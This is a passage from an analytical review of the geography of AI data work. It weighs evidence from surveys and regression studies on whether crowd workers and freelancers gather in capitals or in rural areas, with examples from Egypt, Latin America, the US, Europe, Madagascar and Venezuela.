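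That result is stronger evidence about working-age adults as a whole than about those under 35. A measure that groups everyone from 15 to 64 together cannot show whether a city is gaining 20-year-olds while losing 45-year-olds. A shorter article by Menashe-Oren and Bocquier (2025), *Internal migration does not shape rural and urban population structure*, reports that Asian cities gain people aged 15 to 24, while in Africa net migration varies much less with age. The censuses they used also end in 2014, and few are from northern Africa. Because they classified whole regions as urban or rural, they missed moves within a region, which make up most moves in Egypt.

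### Schooling

Data workers are also unusually well educated. Raymond and colleagues report that 70% of their respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, though their counts, 496 out of 671, come to 74%. CAPMAS found that only 34% of Egyptians in their late twenties had any education beyond secondary school. Educated people under 35 are therefore the most likely to do data work in Egypt, and they are a much narrower group than the working-age population.

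Educated people in Egypt are heavily concentrated in towns and cities, unlike young people in general. Urban areas have 42% of the population but 61% of those with more than secondary schooling. If a researcher attributed the urban surplus of data workers to "prime working age", most of that effect would probably be due to schooling. The 61% figure covers everyone aged six and over. The gap may be narrower among people under 35, because schooling has expanded so much, but it has not closed. The Economic Research Forum's 2023 figures still show lower school enrolment in rural areas.

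Egyptians migrate mainly to join family, marry or work, and few move for education, according to another Economic Research Forum article (2019). Much of the education gap therefore probably opens while people still live where they grew up, and graduates who later move for work may widen it.

A defender of the argument could add schooling to the first premise, which would keep the explanation compositional and fit the Egyptian figures much better. But the tasks rarely require a degree. Tubaro and colleagues found that Venezuelan engineers and scientists seldom used their training in the work itself, but did use it to get around obstacles. They researched clients, wrote bits of code to speed up repetitive steps, and found ways to compensate for old computers, slow connections and power cuts. Whether a connection is usable therefore depends partly on who is using it, so a researcher can't treat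 schooling and connectivity as separate factors and multiply them together.

### Income

Internet access may also follow income. In the CAPMAS survey, 99.8% of Egyptian households had electricity but only about 37% had an internet connection. The survey also found that 40% of people in the entirely urban governorates, which include Cairo and Alexandria, were in the richest fifth of the country by household wealth, while 40% of people in the villages of Upper Egypt, in the south, were in the poorest fifth. Education follows wealth even more closely. More than 40% of people in the richest fifth had gone beyond secondary school, compared with about 5% in the poorest.

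A village may have few connected households because no company offers a decent service there, or because most families cannot afford it. The village would have few data workers in either case, but a new cable would solve only the first problem. Comparing equally wealthy households in towns and villages would help to separate the two explanations. If their internet access were about the same, the urban advantage would mostly reflect differences in wealth.

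Income also affects whether people want the work, which weakens the third premise. Well-off people are more likely to have a good connection, but less likely to be tempted by $1.22 an hour, the Egyptian average. Of the Egyptian respondents, 83% said financial need was their main reason for using the platforms. In Brazil, Tubaro and colleagues found that data work appealed to disadvantaged people who could use a computer, but not much to the better-off. In Argentina, by contrast, it was largely confined to parts of the higher social strata, because workers need financial know-how and contacts to turn their dollar earnings into pesos at a good rate. Two people of the same age with the same connection may therefore choose differently depending on where they live.

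Raymond and colleagues could test the third premise with data they already have, since they asked about schooling, devices and internet access. They would count their respondents by age, education and region, and divide each count by the number of such people in the general population. If graduates in their twenties were about as likely to be respondents in rural Upper Egypt as in Cairo, regional differences in age and education would explain most of the pattern. If the rate were still much higher in Cairo, they could then compare only graduates with a good connection, which would require population figures on internet access by age, education and region.

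## The view that platforms carry work to places short of jobs

The argument from age and internet access assumes that people who are equally able to do data work are equally likely to do it, wherever they live. Others expect people in villages to be more likely to do it, because they have fewer other ways to earn money. If a platform pays $2 an hour throughout a country, someone in the capital who could earn $1.80 an hour in a shop gains 20 cents an hour by working online. Someone in a village where casual work pays $1 an hour gains $1.

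Pay seems to be much the same within a country. The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* analysed earnings on one of the largest crowd-work platforms and found no difference between urban and rural workers, since a task usually pays the same whoever does it.

This view predicts more rural data workers than most surveys have found, so it cannot explain why they gather in cities. If it is right, though, the obstacles keeping villagers out must be bigger than the surveys suggest, because they also outweigh villagers' greater need for the work.

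### Why the internet did not spread jobs earlier

People have predicted since at least the 1960s that telecommunications would make cities unnecessary for work, but cities kept growing. In *ICTs and the urban-rural divide*, Braesemann, Lehdonvirta and Kässi argue that the predictions failed because the internet helped people share information but didn't help them enforce agreements. Employers moved their job advertisements from local newspapers to websites but still interviewed applicants in person.

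Workers need to be reasonably sure they will be paid, and employers need to be reasonably sure they will get the work they pay for. Within one town, contracts, courts and mutual acquaintances help with this. A worker may be unable to identify a client on another continent, let alone sue them, and the client has no reputation to protect among people the worker knows.

Freelancing platforms provide substitutes. The client pays the fee into escrow, where the platform holds it until the freelancer delivers the work. Monitoring software can record what the freelancer does during paid hours. If the client and freelancer disagree, the platform runs a dispute procedure. They also rate each other, and these ratings affect their chances of future business. Workers also use online forums to warn one another about bad clients.

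Crowd workers get a weaker version of this protection. *Unemployment and online labor* (Laitenberger, Viete and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works on Microworkers, the platform used in several of the surveys of data workers. Before accepting a task, workers can see the price, the share of earlier submissions that the employer accepted and how long the employer takes to check them. Afterwards the employer accepts the work, rejects it or asks for a revision, and pays only for accepted work. Workers whose success rate falls to 75% or below cannot continue. A worker with 80 acceptances out of 100 drops to 73% if an employer rejects their next ten tasks, fairly or not.

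These systems let rural workers compete with urban ones but give them no advantage, since a client can hire a stranger in the capital just as safely. Any advantage rural workers have must come from the shortage of local jobs.

### The hope behind the word "microwork"

Development organisations took up the idea early. Leila Janah, the founder of the non-profit Samasource, coined the word "microwork" in a 2008 talk, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Leila Janah’s ‘microwork’*. The word echoes "microfinance", or lending small sums to poor people, and the hope was similarly that many small payments could lift people out of poverty. Outsourcing had made a few people in India and China very rich, and Janah asked why it could not produce "a few dollars for billions of people in poor countries". In a Stanford talk, *Reversing Poverty By Giving People Work*, Janah (2018) argued that giving people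 work helps them more than charity does.

Samasource relied on local intermediaries to bring online work to poor people. Shaughnessy, a professor at Northeastern University, described a model in which a local entrepreneur with a few used laptops and a wireless connection received tasks from companies such as Google and LinkedIn and passed them on to young people with basic English and computer skills. Samasource later became Sama, the Nairobi employer that lost its contract with Meta.

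The World Bank backed a similar project, m2work, with the phone maker Nokia. Jacobin's *The Ghost of the Mechanical Turk* (2017) used Palestine to show why such schemes appealed to governments and donors. About 30% of Palestinian workers were unemployed, and checkpoints kept people from travelling to jobs, so remote work seemed to address both problems. The article criticized talk of flexibility and entrepreneurship for hiding the poor quality of the work.

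The World Bank has since made more modest claims for crowd work. Its study found that most workers spent less than 10 hours a week on it and earned less than a quarter of their income from it. The study concluded that crowd work "cannot be a permanent solution" to unemployment because the tasks are repetitive and offer no career progression. The Bank still recommends it as a stopgap for refugees and people on welfare programmes.

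A shortage of online work also limits what platforms can do for places short of jobs. Stanton and Thomas (2025) report in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* that platforms for short-term remote work have many more job seekers than jobs. They found that workers still earn well above the lowest pay they would accept, partly because searching is laborious for clients and partly because workers differ from one another. The second reason hardly applies to crowd work, where workers are interchangeable. An unemployed villager who joins a crowd-work platform is therefore likely to face more direct competition than a freelancer does.

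### Freelancers in American counties

The best evidence that remote work can reach the countryside comes from the study of American counties by Braesemann, Lehdonvirta and Kässi. They started with all 362,989 projects on a leading freelancing platform from March to August 2013 and kept the 34,198 done by workers in 3,052 counties of the 48 contiguous states.

The rural lead in projects per head could partly reflect the many other differences between rural and metropolitan counties. The researchers therefore used regression to compare counties that were alike in population, education, household income, unemployment, commuting time, firms per head, broadband speed and whether they bordered a metropolitan area. They estimated broadband speed from federal records of the connections available to each county's residents.

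Because the number of projects cannot fall below zero and many counties had none, the researchers used models designed for counts rather than ordinary linear regression. They began with Poisson regression, the standard choice, and then tried negative binomial regression, which allows for more variation between counties. The version that fitted best separately estimated whether a county took part and how many projects it supplied. When the researchers left out a tenth of the counties at a time and predicted their totals from the rest, the predictions correlated at 0.9 with the true numbers.

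With all other variables at their medians, this model predicts 10.0 projects for a metropolitan county and 16.8 for a rural one, about two-thirds more. Every other version of the model also predicted more projects for rural counties.

The figure of 16.8 describes a rural county with typical American schooling, income and broadband, but most rural counties have less of all three. Only 21% of rural counties took part, compared with 45% of all counties. The counties that did not take part were the least populated, least educated and worst connected, and most were farming regions. After adjusting for these differences, being rural did not in itself make a county significantly less likely to take part. Rural Americans who had the means to freelance online therefore seem to have done so more than city people, but large parts of the countryside did not take part.

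Other results fit the job-shortage explanation less well. If people freelance online because there is little work nearby, counties with fewer firms should supply more projects, but the study found that they supplied fewer. The researchers suggest that the number of firms may partly reflect the number of working-age people and of freelancers registered as companies. If so, their measure cannot separate a lack of local employers from a lack of potential freelancers. Braesemann (2021), one of the researchers, later summarized the findings in *Can online labour platforms bring jobs to the countryside?*, writing that participation mirrors local economic opportunity and that the largest freelancer communities are in counties with strong economies, good education and good connections.

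A few busy freelancers may also account for a large share of the projects counted. The sample has about 11 projects per 100,000 Americans, but a single freelancer who completed ten projects in a county of 5,000 people would give that county a rate of 200. The rural lead persisted when the researchers repeatedly re-estimated the model on part of the data, so a handful of unusual counties cannot explain it. But one or two productive freelancers in each of several hundred counties still could, and the countryside would then benefit much less than the rates suggest.

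The researchers scored each type of project by the usual education of people in that occupation, giving data entry 48, illustration 60 and web development 65. Rural counties supplied slightly higher-skilled work than metropolitan ones, even though their residents had less education. The researchers suggest that specialists gain the most from working online, because a small town rarely has enough customers for a narrow skill. They could not tell how many of these specialists had grown up there and how many had moved from a city and brought their occupation with them. Such newcomers may well help a rural economy, but they are not local people who turned to online work because they lacked a job.

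The study is a weak guide to data work. It excludes crowd work, and its explanation for the rural lead depends on scarce skills that someone labelling photographs doesn't need. It also covers six months of 2013 in a rich country, when many people had perhaps not yet heard of such platforms. The researchers call their results exploratory and correlational. They chose the United States partly because its counties are fairly similar and well documented. This makes the comparison more reliable there, but we can infer little from it about Egypt or Brazil.

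### Unemployment and crowd work

Huang, Burtch and colleagues (2020) tested the job-shortage explanation more directly in *Unemployment and Worker Participation in the Gig Economy*, by examining how participation in a leading online labour market changed with local unemployment. They estimated that a 1% rise in a US county's unemployment, which later researchers read as one percentage point, was associated with a 21.8% rise in the number of residents working on the platform. The increase was larger where residents were younger, more educated and better connected.

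Laitenberger and colleagues ran a similar test on crowd work, using the internal records of Microworkers from 2011 to 2015. They followed 657 US commuting zones, which are groups of counties linked by travel to work, for 20 quarters. *Unemployment and Online Labor* (Borchert, Hirth and colleagues, 2018) was a first version of the study.

Following the same places over time removes many of the problems of the county study. If a zone has always had poor internet, that cannot explain why more of its residents registered in 2013 than in 2012. But something else could have changed at the same time. For example, young people interested in online work might leave as jobs vanish.

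To deal with this, the researchers predicted job losses from each zone's mix of industries in 2010 and how those industries later fared in the rest of the country. If drilling companies cut jobs nationwide, a zone that depends on drilling will lose more jobs than one that does not, for reasons unrelated to its residents' interest in microtasks. They then used only the part of local unemployment that these predictions could explain.

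They found that a one-point rise in unemployment increased new registrations by 11.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 19%. More of the newcomers also completed tasks. On weekdays, the extra work appeared mainly between 7 and 11 in the morning, when most employed people are starting their jobs, as one would expect if the newcomers had lost theirs. But the researchers had no information on individuals, so they could not check who was unemployed.

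The effect was larger in zones with fewer graduates, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found for their platform. It was nearly 3 points smaller for each additional 10 percentage points of graduates in the population. The effect was also larger where more people were aged 45 to 64, and smaller where more of people's Facebook friends lived nearby. Perhaps people with many local contacts hear about local jobs and need online work less. These results suggest that crowd work is a realistic fallback for people who could not compete as freelancers.

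The effect of unemployment on platform work may be brief. Laitenberger and colleagues found no significant rise in activity among people who had registered earlier, and concluded that most newcomers soon gave up. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The estimate for earlier users was also positive, at about 8%, but too imprecise to rule out zero, and they report in a footnote that the number of earlier users who completed at least three tasks a quarter did rise with unemployment.

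Places with high unemployment do not necessarily have the most crowd workers, because the 11.4% is a proportional increase on whatever a place had before. If a remote zone gets 10 registrations a quarter and a large coastal city gets 1,000, the same one-point rise in unemployment adds about one registration in the remote zone and 114 in the city. Registrations per worker were highest on the east and west coasts. The researchers also note that economically weak regions tend to adopt new technology more slowly, so a simple comparison between places understates the effect of unemployment.

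The study covers crowd work, only some of which was data work. Many tasks on Microworkers at the time consisted of signing up for newsletters or commenting on blogs, often for small businesses that wanted publicity. Labelling pictures requires no more schooling than these tasks, so unemployed people would probably respond to labelling work in much the same way.

### Outside the United States

No comparable study of local unemployment exists for the main supplier countries in the Global South, but the World Bank has asked workers there about their motives. It posted a questionnaire as a paid task on a large crowd-work platform and received more than 1,000 replies from all regions. A third of rural respondents named a lack of local jobs as a main reason for doing the work, compared with 18% to 21% in capitals and other developed urban areas. This difference is consistent with the view that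 crowd work attracts people who are short of jobs, though most rural respondents did not give this reason. The questionnaire was only in English, which probably excluded many rural workers with the fewest alternatives.

The World Bank also reports that 84% of the respondents lived outside capital cities. *Working Without Borders* (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a larger survey. A survey company questioned people in 17 countries who had happened upon unused web addresses, so it did not need a platform to find them. Among those who did online gig work, which includes freelancing, 9.8% lived in the capital, 27.5% in one of the country's ten largest other cities and 62.6% somewhere smaller. Datta and colleagues call this surprising and see it as a chance to reduce regional inequality.

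The 62.6% figure for smaller places is probably below their share of the population, because China and India weigh heavily in the results and more than four-fifths of people in both countries live outside the capital and the ten largest other cities. In the sub-Saharan countries surveyed (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), 42% of online gig workers lived in the capital. None of these capitals has much more than a tenth of its country's people, so the capitals' share of workers must be around four times their share of the population, or higher. In the Middle East and North Africa, 45% lived in the capital. According to a World Bank blog post, few young online workers in that region live in smaller cities, even though internet coverage there is relatively high.

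The worldwide freelancing study found that capitals were even further ahead in the Global South. Datta and colleagues reply that the study used a single platform and left China, India and South Africa out of its Global South group. This may explain the difference in the global totals, but it hardly explains the figures for Africa, where their own survey also found workers concentrated in the capitals.

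The American rural lead is also hard to reconcile with the Latin American survey, in which urban people were 2.3 to 3.1 times as likely as rural people to appear. If rural Latin Americans who could do the work were 1.68 times as likely to do it as their urban counterparts, as in the county study, urban people would have to be about four to five times as likely as rural people to be able to do it. Datta and colleagues cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that put internet use in developing countries at 72% of urban people and 34% of rural people, a ratio of only about 2. The gap between these ratios could be explained if connections good enough for paid work were much rarer in the countryside than internet use in general, or if rural workers were much less likely to answer the survey. Otherwise, either the shortage of jobs draws rural Latin Americans online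 less strongly than it drew rural Americans, or many of them lack something besides a connection, such as a computer, schooling or knowledge that the platforms exist.

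## The view that cities attract remote work because skills and institutions gather there

Rural people who need work and have an internet connection may still lack skills that clients will pay for. Economists would expect this from agglomeration, the tendency of firms, skilled people and training to gather in the same places because each benefits from being near the others. Braesemann and colleagues argue that agglomeration also explains where remote jobs go, because people learn valuable skills near colleges and employers and then use them to win work online. If so, a village with low living costs and a fast connection will still get few remote jobs.

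### How local employers lead to remote jobs

Specialists need many customers. Firms in a small town may need a sound editor for only one day a month, so whoever does the job probably also films weddings and repairs computers. A city of several million people has enough studios to employ sound editors full time, and people who do one job full time usually get good at it. A college there can fill a course in sound engineering. Its graduates find jobs nearby, meet others in the trade and learn from them which software their clients now want. More studios then open in the city because they can hire people there, and their vacancies attract more students.

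A freelancing platform lets these specialists sell to clients abroad, and they earn more if few other people can do the same work. Braesemann and colleagues grouped the jobs on one large platform into 46 occupations and found that pay was lower in occupations with more applicants per job. Occupations that relied on computing skills paid $16 to $17 an hour on average, and those that relied on language and writing paid $15 to $16. Clerical occupations and those that relied on talking to people paid only $6 to $9.

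However, some scarce skills do not come from big cities. The best-paid occupation was paralegal work, which mainly requires knowledge of the law in the client's country. Announcers also earned well, and the researchers attributed this to their American accents, which people can acquire without a cluster of specialised firms.

An early lead may last because clients look at a freelancer's record. *The polarisation of remote work* (Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, estimated how much past work helps in each occupation. Ten extra past projects were associated with almost two extra projects a year for translators, but only about 0.1 for user support specialists. In occupations like translation, a city whose freelancers joined the platform early could therefore stay ahead of places with equally skilled newcomers.

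Cities may also attract people who would have been skilled anywhere. Braesemann and colleagues think that young, talented people moving to cities for better pay are probably one cause of the concentration of remote work there. In that case, urban colleges and employers contribute less to workers' skills, though they may still be the reason people move. Counts of jobs by region can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to follow individuals and see whether their online earnings rise after they move to a city.

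### Where the jobs on one platform went

The study covers 1.8 million jobs done by about 393,000 people from 2013 to 2020. The researchers started with projects whose identification numbers they already had, looked up the workers, and retrieved those workers' other jobs. Busy freelancers were therefore more likely to enter the data than people with one or two jobs. The researchers matched the city each worker had given to statistics for 139 countries and 597 regions within countries. A freelancer from the provinces who gave the capital as an address would count towards the capital's total, which may exaggerate its lead somewhat.

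Workers in five countries (India, Pakistan, the Philippines, the United States and Bangladesh) did more than half of the jobs. Low living costs explain little of this concentration. Price levels alone accounted for 1% of the variation between countries in the number of jobs, while secondary schooling alone accounted for 22%. The cheapest countries mostly lacked the connections and skills that freelancers need.

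Within countries, the jobs went disproportionately to capital regions. These regions had 3.3 times as many jobs per head as elsewhere in the richer group (the OECD countries and six large emerging economies), and more than 15 times as many in the Global South. Freelancers in capital regions also earned 24% more per hour in the richer group and 53% more in the Global South.

The figure of 15 is an average across countries, and countries where hardly anyone outside the capital used the platform probably raised it. Capital regions did about 40% of all the jobs in the Global South group. If they had 10% of the group's population, an assumed figure, they would have done six times as many jobs per head as the other regions combined. For the ratio to reach 15, they would need to have only about 4% of the population.

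Comparing capitals with everywhere else can understate how urban remote work is. The researchers chose capitals because they are easy to identify, but point out that New York, São Paulo and Zurich are more important economic centres than their national capitals. All three count as "other regions" in the comparison. When they mapped Europe in finer detail, the concentration in cities became clearer, although jobs were more evenly spread in the lower-wage countries of south-eastern Europe.

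Agglomeration does not require a capital or even a very large city. A provincial city with a university and a few software firms might be enough. This may partly reconcile the study with Datta and colleagues' finding that most online gig workers live outside the capital and the ten largest other cities. eTrade for all's *Demand for Online Gig Work Rapidly Rising in Developing Countries* describes these workers as living in "smaller cities". If so, many may have colleges and employers nearby.

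### Population, internet access and capital status

Capital regions also tend to have more schooling, higher incomes and better internet access than other regions. To separate these influences, Braesemann and colleagues used regression to compare regions of the same country in the same year, so national conditions such as the official language could not affect the comparison. Each row below shows a result for the Global South and compares two regions that are alike in everything else the model includes.

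| Difference between the two regions | Coefficient | Difference in jobs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more percentage points of households online | 0.02 per point | About 22% more |
| One more year of schooling on average | 0.07 | About 7% more |
| Twice the population | 0.54 on the logarithm of population | About 45% more |
| Contains the national capital | 1.75 | Nearly six times as many |

The figures in the last column come from treating the coefficients as differences in logarithms. For capital status, *e* to the power of 1.75 is 5.75. For internet access, *e* to the power of 0.2 (10 × 0.02) is 1.22. For population, 2 to the power of 0.54 is 1.45.

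A region with twice as many people as another has only 45% more jobs, or 27% fewer per head, so the size of capital regions does not explain their lead. This does not show whether big cities have an advantage, because a populous region may be a densely settled farming province without a big city.

Household internet access doesn't explain the capital's lead either. A region would need almost 90 more percentage points of households online to match the estimated effect of containing the capital (1.75 ÷ 0.02), and few countries can have a gap that wide. However, the measure doesn't distinguish fast connections from barely usable ones, so the model could miss much of the capital's advantage in connectivity.

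Data on the Global South were patchy, and the researchers were missing 41% of the values in their regional dataset. They filled many gaps with the region's figure for the previous year or the average of the country's other regions. Filling in averages makes regions look more alike than they are, which could have hidden some of the effect of internet access. But when they used only complete records, the coefficient for internet access fell to 0.01, and the coefficient for capital status remained 1.75.

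### Why the percentages are approximate

In the Global South dataset, 58% of the yearly job counts were zero. Researchers often take the logarithm of counts that range from a handful to thousands, because equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal percentage changes. But zero has no logarithm, and leaving out the zeros would have removed most of the regions that the study was meant to explain. Braesemann and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead, which turns a count *x* into

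ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1)).

This formula gives zero for a count of zero. For large counts it nearly equals the logarithm of 2*x*, so differences can be read as percentages. That reading doesn't work for small counts, as the following calculation from the study's coefficients shows.

| Jobs per year in the comparison region | With 10 more points of households online | With twice the population | With capital status |
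|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 14.6 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 122 | 145 | 575 |

In regions with about ten or more jobs, capital status multiplies the count by nearly six. With capital status, a region with one job would have almost seven, and a region with none would have about three, an increase that can't be expressed as a multiple. "Nearly six times as many" is therefore a fair description of the busier regions, but it doesn't apply to the zeros, which made up more than half of the observations.

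The coefficients also depend on how many of the platform's jobs the researchers retrieved. In a larger sample, some counts of zero would have become one and some counts of one would have become ten, which could have changed the estimates even with the same true distribution of work. The capital's large lead would almost certainly remain, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Testing the role of local industry

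The coefficient for capital status reflects every advantage of capitals that the model leaves out. These may include specialised employers and training, but also reliable electricity, easier ways to receive foreign payments, or friends who already freelance. The researchers had little data on local industries in the Global South, so they could not measure how much of capitals' lead comes from agglomeration.

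For the richer group, data were also available on the output of each region's information and communications industry. A region with twice as much output from this industry had about 47% more remote jobs, other things being equal. Regions containing the capital had about 14% more, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These results fit the agglomeration argument well, since the local industry seems to matter and capital status in itself does not seem to.

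The supplement to the earlier version gives a reason for caution. In a simpler model, which compared regions across all countries and years, capital regions had about 2.2 times as many jobs as similar regions, and the size of the local industry made no clear difference. Adding local industry to that model did not reduce the capital's lead. The coefficient for capital status fell from 0.78 to 0.13 only when the researchers restricted the comparison to regions of the same country in the same year, which also raised the coefficient for local industry from about zero to 0.56. The researchers would need to compare the stricter model with and without local industry to find out how much of the capital's lead comes from that industry.

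In regressions that adjust for schooling, internet access and other differences, freelancers in capital regions earned about 8% less per hour than those elsewhere in the richer group, and about 11% less in the Global South. The capitals' raw pay advantages of 24% and 53% therefore seem to reflect things that capitals have more of, such as schooling, rather than a benefit from being in the capital itself. Braesemann and colleagues take the lower adjusted pay as support for the view that platforms benefit specialists outside the main cities.

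That conclusion is less certain for the Global South. The researchers left out regions with fewer than 25 jobs in a year because average pay there was too erratic, which left only 56 of the 305 Global South regions. The provincial regions that remained were unusually successful. Their freelancers may earn as much as similar people in the capital, but we can't infer much from this about the typical province, where perhaps nobody found work on the platform.

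### Why the American counties look different

*ICTs and the urban-rural divide* found more freelancing per head in rural American counties than in metropolitan ones. Three researchers worked on both studies, which draw on similar theories. Specialists in small towns may have the most to gain from a platform, but a place must already have specialists for any of them to work online.

The same theory can fit both results. Suppose, for example, that 10 in every 1,000 city people and 8 in every 1,000 rural people have a skill that sells online. If 5% of the urban specialists and 10% of the rural ones freelance on a platform, the city has 0.5 freelancers per 1,000 people and the countryside has 0.8. If only 1 in 1,000 rural people has such a skill, the countryside has just 0.1 freelancers per 1,000 people, even though rural specialists are still twice as likely as urban ones to freelance.

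Rural America may be closer to the first case and much of the Global South closer to the second. Even in the United States, the counties with the least schooling and the worst connections mostly took no part. In parts of Europe, freelancers are fairly evenly spread, and Braesemann and colleagues found active communities in both cities and rural regions in France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Romania and the United Kingdom.

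The two studies also grouped places differently. The worldwide study counts New York, San Francisco and the farming counties of Nebraska all as regions outside the capital. A country's rural freelancers and its capital could both be very active, especially if its medium-sized towns did little online work.

The studies also differ in their controls. Both adjusted for schooling and income, but only the county study adjusted for the number of local firms. According to the agglomeration argument, cities attract remote jobs partly because they have better-educated residents and more firms. A model that compares places with equal schooling and numbers of firms removes much of that advantage. The rural lead of about two-thirds in the county study is therefore compatible with a large urban advantage in skills. However, the adjustment can't fully explain the rural lead, because rural counties were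 also ahead per person before it was made.

Timing may also matter, because the county data come from six months of 2013, while the worldwide data run to 2020. Over that period, the capital regions' share of jobs in the richer group grew from about 13% to 19%. Freelancing may have been less concentrated at the time of the county study than it later became, though the worldwide figures cannot show whether rural America's share fell.

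### Does the argument apply to data work?

Neither study covers crowd work. The supplement to the worldwide study states that its data contain larger projects and "not crowd- or click work".

A bigger problem is that the agglomeration argument depends on hard-to-acquire skills that many data tasks don't require. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, microtasks need only basic reading or number skills, and the work usually has no offline equivalent. On Microworkers in the years they studied, new workers had to verify an email address and a phone number before starting, and employers could select workers by country and platform rating. A worker from a city with excellent colleges has no obvious advantage under these rules.

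In the worldwide study, Braesemann and colleagues use data entry as an example of work that requires little specialised knowledge, so global competition pushes down its pay. By their reasoning, cities should have the largest advantage in fields such as data science and the smallest in simple data entry. They know the occupation and location of each job, so they could check whether data entry is spread more evenly across regions than programming. If data entry were just as concentrated in capitals, something other than scarce skills would have to explain why.

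However, data workers are much better educated than their tasks require, in Europe as well as in Egypt and Venezuela. For *Lost in the crowd?*, Morgan, van Zoonen and ter Hoeven (2023) surveyed microworkers in all 27 EU countries and found that about 28% had a master's degree, 19% an undergraduate degree and 2% a doctorate. Only 2% had not finished high school.

Graduates may be more likely to find the platforms and understand their instructions. Most of the largest international platforms operate in English, which in much of the world favours people with more schooling. Surveys may also exaggerate the share of graduates, particularly English-language ones like the European survey. But the Egyptian survey was in Arabic and found an even higher share.

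Since graduates tend to live in cities, their schooling alone could concentrate data workers there. This claim is weaker than the agglomeration argument because it requires only universities and a reason for graduates to stay nearby, not specialised employers or professional contacts. It implies that a university town with few technology firms could have more data workers than a city that relies on its technology firms to attract remote work. High graduate unemployment might produce more data workers than a thriving software industry, because skilled people with good local jobs have little reason to label pictures for a few cents each.

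Braesemann and colleagues warn that training schemes such as Ajira Digital, which aims to bring online work to Kenyans, could make things worse if they add workers to occupations that are already crowded. They recommend training in skills that are in demand, more local jobs and reliable internet. These measures could give freelancers some of what a city offers. Crowd workers would gain less, because better skills rarely earn them more on tasks that pay everyone the same. Training might help some of them leave data work for freelancing, but it would not bring more data work to their town.

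### Maps of crowd work within countries

Few researchers have mapped crowd work in enough detail to test these claims. Morgan and colleagues came closest in Europe. In November and December 2021, they posted a short survey on six platforms, and also hid it inside image-labelling and other tasks to reach people who don't normally take surveys. Respondents marked their location on a map with a pin, as precisely as they wished, and the researchers compared each pin with the location of the respondent's internet connection. They kept 5,239 responses.

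They found that microworkers were unevenly spread across the European Union and that their numbers did not simply follow population density. This suggests that something about certain places encourages microwork, but it could be anything from a lack of jobs to a particular platform's popularity. Germany, for example, had 27% of the respondents and about 19% of the EU's population, a concentration ratio of 1.4. But two-thirds of all respondents came through Clickworker, a German company. In the other European survey, by Miceli and colleagues, a third of the respondents lived in Portugal.

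Morgan and colleagues also cite a 2018 ILO study in which 80% of microworkers worldwide lived in urban or suburban areas. That is about 1.4 times the world's urban share by national definitions, but no higher than its urban share under the UN's standard method. Either ratio is far below the 15-to-1 lead of capital regions in freelancing, and the study is weak evidence that microworkers gather in cities at all.

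Laitenberger and colleagues found high rates of registration on the two coasts of the United States. This fits the agglomeration argument, since many of the country's largest cities and technology firms are there. But the commuting zones they mapped averaged nearly 390,000 people, and a zone can include both a city and the farmland around it, so the map can't show whether the workers lived in the city.

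Their results on unemployment are more informative about skills. Highly educated people may be over-represented among crowd workers in normal times, but job losses raised registrations most in places with few graduates, so people with less schooling evidently do sign up when they need the money. A shortage of specialised skills therefore explains the lack of freelancers in the countryside much better than the lack of crowd workers there.

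## The view that buyers and intermediaries decide where the work goes

Tubaro and colleagues start with the companies that buy the work, whereas the explanations so far all start with the workers' age, schooling, internet access and local alternatives. Before anyone in Caracas or Antananarivo sees a task, an AI company has decided not to hire its own staff for it, has chosen between an open platform and a contractor, and has often chosen a country too. Workers then gather where these companies send the work. *Where does AI come from?*, the comparison of France, Madagascar and Venezuela, makes the argument most fully.

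### Platforms for volume, firms for trust

AI companies keep well-paid engineering and product design in-house but outsource data work, which relieves them of responsibility for the workers' wages and conditions. Because sending data abroad costs little, the supplier can be in a low-wage country.

Tubaro and colleagues use a distinction from economic sociology, between arm's-length deals and embedded ties, to explain how companies choose a supplier. In an arm's-length deal, the two sides know little about each other beyond the price and the order. Embedded ties are longer relationships in which both sides share information, solve problems together and have some reason to trust each other.

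An arm's-length deal suits a company that suddenly needs 10,000 recordings of many different voices, because it can post the task on a platform. For confidential work, a company wants a contractor who will train staff, check their output and keep the work secret. Open platforms therefore carry mostly preparation, while verification and impersonation go mostly to firms, or to chains of subcontractors that supervise workers closely.

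### France, Madagascar and Venezuela

| | France | Madagascar | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main buyers | French companies on the local platform | French companies | American companies, then European ones |
| Main intermediaries | Online platforms, sometimes with several subcontractors | Small and medium-sized local firms, some of them informal | International platforms, plus brokers who convert the pay |
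| Usual workplace | Home | Company premises | Home |
| Functions | Preparation on open platforms, verification through chains of subcontractors | Preparation, verification and impersonation | Mostly preparation |

France both produces advanced AI and supplies data workers. Casilli and colleagues surveyed 908 users of a platform that accepted only French residents and whose clients were mostly French. They say this work stays in the country because it requires knowledge of French language and culture. Over two-thirds of the workers surveyed had another job.

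French AI companies send other work abroad. Researchers from the same project interviewed founders and employees of 22 AI firms in Paris. Their article in The Conversation, *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*, reports that most of the firms' outsourced data work went to contractors in Madagascar. Workers there entered product data for online shops, transcribed newspaper articles and updated maps for military use.

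In Madagascar, the researchers saw verification only in formal companies, which fits the argument about trust. They saw impersonation in both formal companies and informal businesses. This fits less well, because a buyer with a secret to keep should prefer an established firm. Perhaps some buyers did not know how far down the chain their work had gone.

Venezuela had almost no industry that could have taken such contracts. Computing services made up only 0.02% of its exports from 2005 to 2010. When the economy collapsed, foreign companies had few local firms to hire, and people went to the platforms on their own. They got some of the lowest-paid work. Solving a thousand captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, usually paid $0.50 to $1.50. A set of selfies for training face recognition paid $3 to $5. One platform temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in each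 international project, citing poor quality.

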